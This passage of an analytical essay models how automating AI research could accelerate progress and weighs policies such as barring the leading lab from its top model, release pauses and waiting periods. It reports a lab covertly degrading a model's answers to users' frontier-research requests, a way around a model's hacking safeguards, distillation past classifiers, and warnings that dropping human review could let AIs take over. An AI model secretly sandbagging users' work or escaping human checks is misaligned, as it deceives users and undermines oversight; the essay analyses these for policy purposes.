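Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. K stays fixed, because better software doesn't create more chips. Replacing L with S in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to S^(am − b). This rate rises as software improves if am is greater than b, and falls if am is less than b.

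For example, with the made-up values a = 0.5, m = 1 and b = 0.4, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. If b is 0.7 instead, each doubling lowers it by about 13 percent.

The "explosion" builds gradually, and the "fizzle" can start with a very large burst of progress. If the growth rate rises 7 percent with each doubling, software has to become about a thousand times better before the growth rate doubles. For the case where the growth rate falls 13 percent with each doubling, suppose the switch to AI researchers gives a lab a hundred times as much labour. Research effort, and with it the growth rate, jumps tenfold. The growth rate then takes about 17 doublings to fall back to where it was, by which time software is roughly 100,000 times better. If software had been doubling every 4.5 months, the lab would get through those doublings in about two and a half years, instead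 of the more than six they would have taken at the old pace.

In practice, the stock of chips also keeps growing. In the b = 0.7 case, if staff and chips grow equally fast, software made by people eventually grows about 1.4 times as fast as the stock of chips. If AI researchers make the software, it grows five times as fast as the stock of chips, because the number of AI researchers grows with both the stock of chips and better software. Progress would be permanently faster, but its growth rate would not keep rising.

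### What the numbers might be

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the actual values may well favour acceleration. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In their simpler version of the model, which leaves out compute, progress accelerates if m is larger than b. Their values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's analysis of historical data on three subfields of AI research, where the central estimates of m/b range from 1.2 to 1.9.

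Across the subfields, m averages 1.40 and b averages 1.01. Each doubling of software would then raise the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

This is a lot to conclude from weak data. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent interval for the ratio includes values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers. An m of 1.40 is also strange, since it means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that m is at most 1.

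Compute is a bigger problem. It grew rapidly throughout the period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the ratio too high. The error could be large enough to reverse the conclusion. If the estimates describe labour and compute growing together, and labour should get half the weight, then a times m is 0.70, well below 1.01, and each doubling would cut the growth rate by about 19 percent. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, which would make the ratio too low.

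Cunningham and colleagues use another method, which doesn't require knowing the weight of labour. They ask how much more research a lab gets done when its model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue even if the lab stopped adding staff and chips, and they calculate the increase in research per point that would produce it.

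They assume that research inputs and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually brings an equal percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points raise research effort enough to multiply efficiency by 2.7 again, which requires about 15 percent more research effort per point.

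The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of that period and later gave them the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponded to an increase of about 9 percent. Fourfold is probably too high. Uplift would have had to reach nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to meet the threshold. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about that much, but with newer models, which presumably score higher and so would need an even larger uplift to meet the threshold.

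Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is fragile. They list estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold. With a tenfold gain and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent is enough. With a 2.5-fold gain, an estimate for pretraining at frontier scale, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. A point has also probably become more valuable over time, because early gains in capability hardly helped anyone do research. In a July note on METR's website (METR, 2026), two of the economists, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

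They would most like a randomised trial of how much more people get done with a better model. METR ran a small one in November, a pilot in which participants worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. That gain would reach 15 percent per index point only if the two models were no more than about four points apart and all research resembled the pilot's task. A larger trial that covered several kinds of research and reported the models' index scores would give a better estimate of the least certain number in the calculation.

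### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra starts from the doubled pace at Anthropic and uses the model to work out how much extra labour AI would have to supply to produce it.

Overall progress combines software gains with growth in training compute. Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing as before, so the whole speed-up had to come from software. If software used to account for two thirds of progress, it must now improve 2.5 times as fast; if half, three times as fast. Because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three times.

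To estimate labour from software progress, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally (a = 0.5 in the model) and that experiment compute did not also jump. Research effort then grows only with the square root of labour, so the lab needs four to nine times the labour for two to three times the software progress.

Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that has moved faster for months has used up its easy ideas faster. Hiring used to make up for this, but the human staff is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour just to hold the new pace. With this included, she estimates an uplift of perhaps tenfold, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

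The squaring affects the result most. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the range of four to nine becomes about 3.5 to 7. If the weight is one third, the range becomes 8 to 27. No one has measured the weight well enough to choose between these values.

The assumption about experiment compute is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because ideas are worth little until they are tested. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as it would otherwise have had, a threefold gain in software would take 4.5 times the labour instead of nine times. Tadepalli calculates that, with such a build-up, AI accounts for less than 50 percent of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess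 of 80 percent. The incentive is real, but it isn't evidence of how many chips Anthropic actually moved to experiments.

Cotra also suggests that if AI has already sped up researchers this much and better models speed them up further, the gains could compound very quickly. In the subtitle of her essay, she says the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. The last step of her own argument is a good reason not to extrapolate naively, because part of every increase in uplift is needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is worrying, but a bottleneck that would appear at ten times the old pace might not be visible at twice the old pace.

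### Whether researchers can replace experiments

In the model above, labour can make up for missing compute to a fixed extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure that extent by estimating the elasticity of substitution. This describes how strongly labs shift from researchers to chips when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. If it is above 1, one can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, progress requires both, and extra researchers soon run out of experiments to learn from.

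| Labour and experiment compute are | Elasticity | With fixed compute and AI labour, progress accelerates without limit if |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | Above 1 | m > b |
| In between, as in the model above | 1 | am > b |
| Complements | Below 1 | b < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

The case with m = 1 and b = 0.7 fails the condition in the middle row but meets the one for good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for complements fairly implausible. It requires ideas to get easier to find, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

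Good researchers waste fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design smaller tests and predict the results of large runs from small ones. Labs already make some such predictions from very small models. But some ideas show their full benefit only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small ones when it uses little, so even a million brilliant AI researchers limited to small experiments might have overlooked it.

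Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute are very good substitutes.

Then, instead of raw compute, they counted experiments near the size of a frontier model. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot substitute for experiments at all.

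More observations of the same kind would not settle this, because the disagreement is about whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of runs near full size. Better software doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training equally. If the lab then trains a bigger model, its experiments have to grow too.

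The data are also poorest on research compute, where the two estimates diverge. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That puts the ratio of experiments to training at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may not define an experiment in the same way.

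Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the most pessimistic view, treating experiment compute as the only input to research. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they forecast that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. The forecast is useful for a world without a software explosion, but it can't be evidence against one, because the model assumes that one can't happen. The acceleration at Anthropic is also hard to explain with this model unless the company's experiment compute jumped.

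A lab could learn much more by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but admit it would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would cost less than varying the number of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. People estimate their own speed badly, as we have seen, so this survey would be a poor substitute for the experiment, but it would still be better than the present data.

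### What a tenth of the compute would do

Suppose a lab loses 90 percent of the computing power it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training, and divides the rest as before. In simulations based on the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI development, the lab takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to a much higher one as a lab whose compute stays at the old level. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times. The gap would be wider if the other lab kept buying chips.

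The lab keeps its best model but can add training at only a tenth of the former rate, so progress first drops tenfold. It then partly recovers, because software continues to improve and each remaining chip achieves more. The recovery is incomplete because software improves more slowly with fewer experiments, and because the lab needs better software to reach the same capability with a tenth of the chips, so it has to find harder ideas.

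If research effort falls by a factor d, the slowdown settles at

slowdown = (d × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

For example, the slowdown is 5.8 when d = 4 and b = 0.7. It is close to d if ideas hardly get harder to find, and it approaches the full factor of ten if they get harder very quickly.

The simulations give experiment compute almost all the weight in research effort, partly because of a poll of people who do AI research. This assumes that extra research labor can do little to make up for lost experiment compute, which is disputed. But a cut to all of a lab's compute would hurt even a lab whose AI systems could do research without most experiments, because those systems also run on chips. A limit on experiments alone would be much easier to get around, since the lab could use the freed chips to run more of these systems.

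If the cut comes about two years before AI can take over all coding, the median slowdown is closer to five times. One simplification probably makes the estimate too low. The simulated lab can always continue training its existing model, but a real lab sometimes has to start from scratch, which is especially slow with few chips.

### How long each round takes

The growth formula treats improvement as continuous, but a real lab has to finish a model before the model can help. Ord shows that this changes the most extreme predictions. He discusses an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems develop faster computers and also run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite.

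This only works if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. If no round can take less than three months, the doublings speed up at first but then settle at one every three months. Speed then grows sixteenfold a year, which is fast but finite. Ord considers something like this likely. Growth would accelerate while AI replaces slow human steps, continue for a time at a high but steady rate, and level off as the systems approach some limit. That limit might come from the chips, the training data or neural networks themselves, and be well short of perfect intelligence.

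Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Labs can shorten the self-improvement loop by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining, or by making training more efficient, though it is unclear how far either can go. An agent can already rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

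Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report how long their loops take. This would be useful, and it would be easy because any lab knows when it started a model and when its researchers began to use it. But he warns that nobody can work out whether an explosion is coming from returns over a limited period, since returns may change later.

### Why returns might slow

The futurist Ramez Naam takes a sceptical view in his essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). His doubt is reasonable, because in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken ever more research. Chip designers have used better chips to design the next ones for decades, but they still needed far more people to maintain the pace. AI software has improved faster than any of these, but the labs' inputs have also grown faster.

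AI also helps more with some tasks than others. It should help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a chip, but many of these tasks have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of what the chip can do, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Once AI has improved the easy parts, the parts it can't improve determine the pace. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and it would look so much like the start of an explosion that we couldn't tell them apart by measuring acceleration over a single year.

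Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, so a shortage may slow AI research less than fields like biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow. Self-improvement could therefore continue in code and mathematics while other abilities lag behind.

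Any of these could be enough, because the acceleration stops if any one step in the loop weakens. More capable AI has to produce more research, more research has to produce better software, and better software has to produce AI that is better at research, not merely at tests. In particular, the weight of labour may fall as labour becomes abundant, since the ten-thousandth AI researcher waiting for the same chips adds very little.

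Chan and colleagues reply by estimating how many AI researchers a lab could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and they estimate that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If OpenAI's models matched expert researchers at today's running costs, it would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. It could assign many of them to whatever was holding up the rest. This is the best argument against assuming that today's bottlenecks will last, but it is weakest against the shortage of compute, because the AI researchers would need chips both to think and to test their ideas.

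Human review is another bottleneck. If a researcher spends one hour in ten checking results, AI can't make the whole job more than ten times faster by speeding up the rest. As it approaches that limit, checking takes up a larger share of the researcher's time. If the work also becomes harder to understand, checking takes longer and the gain is smaller.

A lab can choose to check less, or to let AI do the checking, but it can't choose to have more chips than it owns. Cotra said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people can either check everything and slow progress down, or stop checking and give the AIs the power to take over. A lab that fears falling behind has a reason to stop checking, so review will slow the loop only as long as somebody insists on it.

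## Barring a lab from using its own best model while others keep access

Scarce chips and human review may slow RSI even without new rules. In June 2026 Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, proposed a rule to slow it. The lab with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use that model for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard called this an "easy solution" in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced.

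Howard supported the rule because he thought the frontier would "by definition" stop advancing, and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He was reacting to Anthropic, which had just released Claude Fable 5 with limits on the help it gives people building frontier models, while Anthropic's own researchers kept using the underlying model.

Howard does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open RSI up to as many people as possible. He argued that a company that has the best model and calls for slowing down should make sure it can't use that model. Anthropic had written that same month that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing, so the proposal is partly a test of sincerity. But many other people do want a slowdown, and whether the rule would produce one matters to them.

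### Why the frontier would keep moving

Progress at the frontier would stop only if nobody could improve on the top model without using it. Labs built better models for years before models could help much with the research, and the leading lab would keep its staff, chips and older models. The labs behind it would also get to use the top model, a better research tool than they had before.

Suppose lab A's best model scores 100 on some scale of capability and lab B's scores 96. Research aided by the top model adds 2 points a month, and research aided by the previous model adds 1.6. Under the rule, A has to use its previous model and gains 1.6 points a month, while B can use A's top model and gains 2. B closes the four-point gap in ten months, when both labs reach 116. A would have reached 116 in eight months by using its own best model, so the rule delays the frontier by two months. B then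 takes the lead and has to stop using its own best model.

A keeps progressing because the models it can use also improve. Each time A finishes a new top model, the previous one no longer ranks first and A can start using it, so the rule in effect keeps A one model behind.

The numbers in the example are invented, but they are close to the limited evidence available. If Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as their earlier 14 points a year, they gain about 2.2 points a month. The best guide to the difference between the two models is METR's pilot, which found a 1.8-fold gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5. Under Cotra's assumptions about how labour turns into progress, that gain would make a lab progress 17 to 23 percent faster, compared with 25 percent in the example. Anthropic also released other models between those two, so a lab that is only one model behind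 would probably lose less.

Changing the assumptions changes how long B takes to catch up, and sometimes how long the delay is:

| Assumption | Months until the labs draw level | Score at that point | Months A would have needed without the rule | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 116 | 8 | 2 |
| A uses no AI at all and gains 1 point a month | 4 | 104 | 2 | 2 |
| B gains only 1.8 points a month from the top model | 20 | 132 | 16 | 4 |
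| B starts at 80 | 50 | 180 | 40 | 10 |

Taking all AI away from A delays the frontier no longer than taking away one model, if B can use the top model as well as A could. B then moves at the speed A would have had, but starts four points, or two months, behind. Once B overtakes A, the frontier is two months behind where A would have put it. A harsher rule makes B overtake A sooner but doesn't lengthen that delay.

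The delay is longer if B can't make full use of the model. B may have fewer chips for testing the ideas the model produces. B may also hesitate to send its research code to a rival's servers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, though it promises not to train on business customers' data and to use that data only for safety. If B gains no more than 1.6 points a month even with the top model, it never catches up, and the frontier advances 20 percent more slowly for as long as the rule lasts.

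B starting far behind has much the same effect. If B starts at 80, it takes more than four years to catch up with A, and until then the rule limits how fast A can progress. Howard's rule slows the frontier by barring the leader from using its best model, but giving everyone else that model speeds up any lab that might replace the leader. The rule therefore slows progress most when the rivals are too weak to benefit from it.

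Once the labs are level, the rule applies to whichever lab is ahead. If the restriction switches promptly, each lab leads about half the time, and both average 1.8 points a month. After 20 months the frontier is at 134 instead of 140, a delay of three months. If the rule bars the leader from using any AI, the frontier is at 128, a delay of six months. Applying the rule repeatedly therefore causes a longer delay than the first round alone, and the length of the delay starts to depend on how strict the rule is.

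But the effect shrinks as more labs reach the frontier, because the restriction applies to only one of them at a time. With five evenly matched labs, each leads a fifth of the time, and the average pace is 1.92 points a month, a slowdown of 4 percent.

Another, smaller gap in the restriction is that the leader may still use its rivals' models, as well as its own older ones, if the rivals will sell to it. When the second-best model is nearly as good as the best, losing access to the best slows the leader very little. The leader can also run experiments on the chips that used to run the top model for its researchers, which makes up for some of the lost labour.

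### Ways around the rule

A lab could exploit the word "top-ranked" to keep using its best model, because outsiders can rank only the models they know about, and labs use models before they release them. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects), the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Anthropic had finished training Fable 5 at least two months before the public could use it. He dates this from the first announcement of a Mythos model, which he admits is an imperfect measure, and he assumes that a smarter version was already well under way. If the ranking covered only released models, Anthropic would have had to stop using Fable 5 at about the time it had a better model.

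The rule would therefore have to cover unreleased models from the day they are useful. It would also have to force their release, since Howard wants everyone else to have access. Otherwise a lab could keep its best model to itself and lose only the revenue from releasing it. That might be worthwhile for the commercial reasons Field and colleagues heard in their interviews. If releasing a model also meant losing it as a research tool, labs would have one more reason not to release it.

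A lab could also release the model but keep it out of first place. It could easily lower the model's score, for example by selling a smaller version or giving it less time to think. Indexes also reward different skills, as Epoch AI's and Anthropic's probably do. Depending on the index, a lab whose model was the best at AI research but second best at mathematics might be free to use it. The rule would need a ranking based on AI research, and someone would have to test models straight from the labs.

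Another problem with forcing a lab to share its model is that rivals can copy it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, which can be much cheaper than discovering how to build the better one. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this to Claude by developers in authoritarian countries. If copying lets B recover three of its four missing points, the labs draw level after two and a half months, and the delay falls to half a month. Copying alone won't take B much beyond A, so it doesn't directly advance the frontier, but it narrows the gap that the delay depends on.

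Anthropic tries to catch such attempts with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect forbidden requests and stop the main model from answering them. Lambert doubts that this can fully work. He suspects that reasoning models tend to reveal their reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models, and that a lab could suppress it fully only by making its product worse. He offers this as a hypothesis because the labs publish few details. If a leader under Howard's rule ran these classifiers, it could also block a competitor's legitimate research and call it copying.

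Existing contracts would also have to change. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Under Howard's rule, everyone except Anthropic should be free to do this.

### Concentrated power and spreading danger

The arithmetic supports Howard's second reason much better than his first. In the example, a four-point lead disappears within ten months, and no lab gets far ahead afterwards. The rule is well designed for keeping labs level, provided that they comply.

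Many people in the field worry about the opposite arrangement, in which only the lab can use its best model. Field and colleagues report that the concerns their participants raised most often were the concentration of power and faster AI progress out of public view. One participant pointed out that outsiders have less information when labs use models only internally. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that within a year or two each frontier lab's workforce will grow from thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI, and that the public will see almost none of it. If no rival could hire the same workforce, a lab would have an advantage that ordinary competition could not easily undo.

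Lambert adds that research outside the labs makes AI safer because it helps more people understand the technology. He thinks one private company cannot keep control of something so powerful, and that in the long run either governments will control AI or it will be open. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argues that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity on balance.

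Price would still limit how much others could use the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, under half the price of Mythos Preview. At list prices, one person using agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October would spend $600,000 a year. A rival lab can afford that, but most university departments can't. Training a frontier model also takes chips that most others don't have. In practice, the rule would spread power from one lab to perhaps four or five, which is an improvement but far from democratising RSI.

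The first argument against wide access is the risk of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, describes an exercise in which biologists and language-model experts worked together on plans to protect crops from an engineered disease. Three of the six teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had only general microbiologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken about 72 working days without AI. The exercise was benign and very small, but a model that can stand in for a specialist in crop protection may also do so for someone designing a pathogen.

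Howard's rule doesn't require a lab to give the public help with biology or hacking. A lab can block those uses and still let people use the model to build AI, and Anthropic already has separate classifiers for these areas. The separation is imperfect, because a rival that uses the top model to train its own can leave out the safeguards. Anthropic raised this concern in February, writing that its models might speed up other developers whose systems pose similar risks, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

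How much weight this deserves depends on whether the leading lab is more careful than the labs behind it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a responsible company improves the whole industry by example, and that it has more influence when it leads. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In June, Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Howard's rule would pass the lead to another lab within months, regardless of how careful that lab is.

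A lead can also be useful for safety. A lab that is four months ahead can use two of them to test a model and still be first. If a rule keeps all labs level, a lab that stops to investigate a problem will fall behind unless the others stop too. But a lab can also use its lead to get further ahead, and outsiders can't compel it to do otherwise. Every leading lab has an interest in believing that it is the careful one, so its own opinion is weak evidence. I would need evidence from outside the labs to prefer one leader over another.

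### What Anthropic withdrew and what it kept

Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 was nearly the reverse of Howard's rule. The company restricted outsiders' use of its best model for frontier AI research but left its own researchers free to use it.

The system card published with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 described limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were building pretraining pipelines or the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. The model would still answer such requests, but less well, and the user wouldn't know. Anthropic could do this by altering the text that reached the model, steering its internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small number of its weights. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that these limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

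Those percentages are weak evidence of the effect on AI research. Few organisations build frontier models, so a filter could greatly affect all of them while catching only a tiny share of traffic. But the biggest rivals have strong models of their own, and the terms of service already barred them from using Claude for this work, so the limits probably fell hardest on start-ups and researchers who build open models.

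The reaction was angry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Lambert calling the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The secrecy was hard to defend even on Anthropic's own terms. The same system card lists undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic had deliberately built a mild version of that behaviour.

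Anthropic backed down within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to launch. The company called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

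Anthropic stopped concealing the limits and deliberately weakening answers, but it kept the limits themselves. The revised system card, dated 11 June, still lists frontier AI development among the things that Fable 5's classifiers block. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to handle blocked requests. Anthropic also warned that the visible filters might stop more harmless requests while it refined them, so the old estimate of 0.03 percent may not apply to the new version.

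This was more honest, because a researcher who gets a worse answer now knows it and can go elsewhere. But it did not address Howard's complaint. Willison wrote that dropping this category of refusals would have been much better.

The motive is harder to establish. Anthropic says it is worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it is uncertain how severe the risk is. But a company worried about the overall pace would first consider limiting its own researchers, who have the best model and plenty of chips. A section heading in the revised card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", which is probably the more accurate name. A company can want both to avoid speeding up AI development and to hold back competitors, and if it sincerely believes it is the safest, it will find it hard to tell these motives apart.

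With the same two labs as before, four policies lead to these scores after ten months:

| Who may use the top model for AI research | Lab A | Lab B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 120 | 116 | 4 |
| Only B (Howard's rule) | 116 | 116 | 0 |
| Only A (the limits on Fable 5) | 120 | 112 | 8 |
| Neither lab | 116 | 112 | 4 |

Limiting only outsiders doubles the gap between the labs but doesn't slow the frontier. Anthropic's policy can delay less careful labs from catching up, but it can't slow RSI at the leading lab. Barring both labs slows the frontier as much as Howard's rule does in these ten months, and keeps slowing it afterwards because neither lab overtakes the other. It also preserves A's lead, which Howard would dislike.

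### Restricted and paused releases

A lab can widen the access gap without a rule about AI research, by deciding who gets a model and when. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that the company thought the model was too good at finding security flaws for general release. This restriction was unrelated to RSI, but it widened the access gap as much as one motivated by RSI would have.

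Mythos Preview was roughly five points ahead of Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. At Anthropic's earlier rate of progress, that lead equals about four months. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, when the company asked them how much it helped, so they had a model of this class at least two months before the public did.

Fable 5 closed most of the gap on 9 June, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fable 5 scored 80 percent and Mythos 5 scored 80.3. Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of sessions never fell back to the older model, Opus 4.8. For requests that do fall back, the gap is the difference between two generations of model. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, and on the hard part of FrontierCode, a newer coding test, it scored 13.4 percent, against 29.3 for Fable 5.

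Technical users also run into the filters more often than the average suggests. In a test of command-line work, safety refusals caused Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8 in 21 percent of trials. A single figure for the access gap is therefore misleading. In June, the gap was close to zero for someone drafting a contract and large for someone designing a training system, and only the latter gap affects RSI. In September, Anthropic again used two versions with different safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models.

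The US government made the gap much wider for a few weeks. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that general access returned the next day.

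The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is a rare case of a government barring part of a lab's staff from the lab's best model. Anthropic could estimate the effect on research by comparing how much work its foreign and American researchers completed in those weeks, though it would have to allow for colleagues covering for each other. It has published no such comparison. The order was poorly targeted as a restraint on RSI, because every customer lost access while American staff, as far as Anthropic's description shows, could still use the models for research.

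In November, Anthropic voluntarily widened the gap again by pausing general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The same announcement included two other measures, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*: a delay of at least six weeks in training the next generation, and a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one.

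The three measures affect the access gap differently. Delaying training leaves it roughly unchanged, because insiders and outsiders both wait longer for future models. Waiting before internal use slightly shortens the insiders' head start. Pausing release widens the gap, because customers keep their current models while the lab's own continue to improve. At 2.2 points a month, a three-month pause would add between six and seven points to the gap, more than Mythos Preview added in the spring. The actual increase should be smaller for now, because the delay in training means Anthropic can only improve the models it already has.

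A pause on release still makes sense if the danger is misuse, because it keeps the model from criminals. It also stops rivals from copying the model or doing research with it. But it slows the labs that trail Anthropic, and it slows Anthropic itself only through lost sales. Investors didn't seem to expect much of a loss, since the shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This directly takes labour away from AI research and probably slows Anthropic more than the pause on release does.

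## Making a lab wait before it uses a new model for research

Howard's rule would stop a lab from using its own best model for as long as that model ranked first. A waiting period, or deployment lag, is milder and applies to every lab. Each lab may use a new model for AI research only after a set time. Until then, its researchers have to work with the best model whose waiting period has ended.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period in federal law during which nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In it, Amodei argues that RSI is a matter of degree. He calls it unremarkable that labs have long used models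 to filter data and speed up the arithmetic on their chips, but he thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He wants the waiting period to mark a line between these extremes.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on the capabilities of future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit.

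### What starts the clock

The day a model is finished is hard to pin down, because training takes months and researchers may find the copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints, useful long before the last one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore proposes a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. The lab sends an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. The wait begins that day and lasts 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 later, and until it ends the lab may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.

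This is stricter than Anthropic's experiment, which delays only research on capabilities. Under Anthropic's wording, the company's lawyers or safety researchers could use a new model from the first day.

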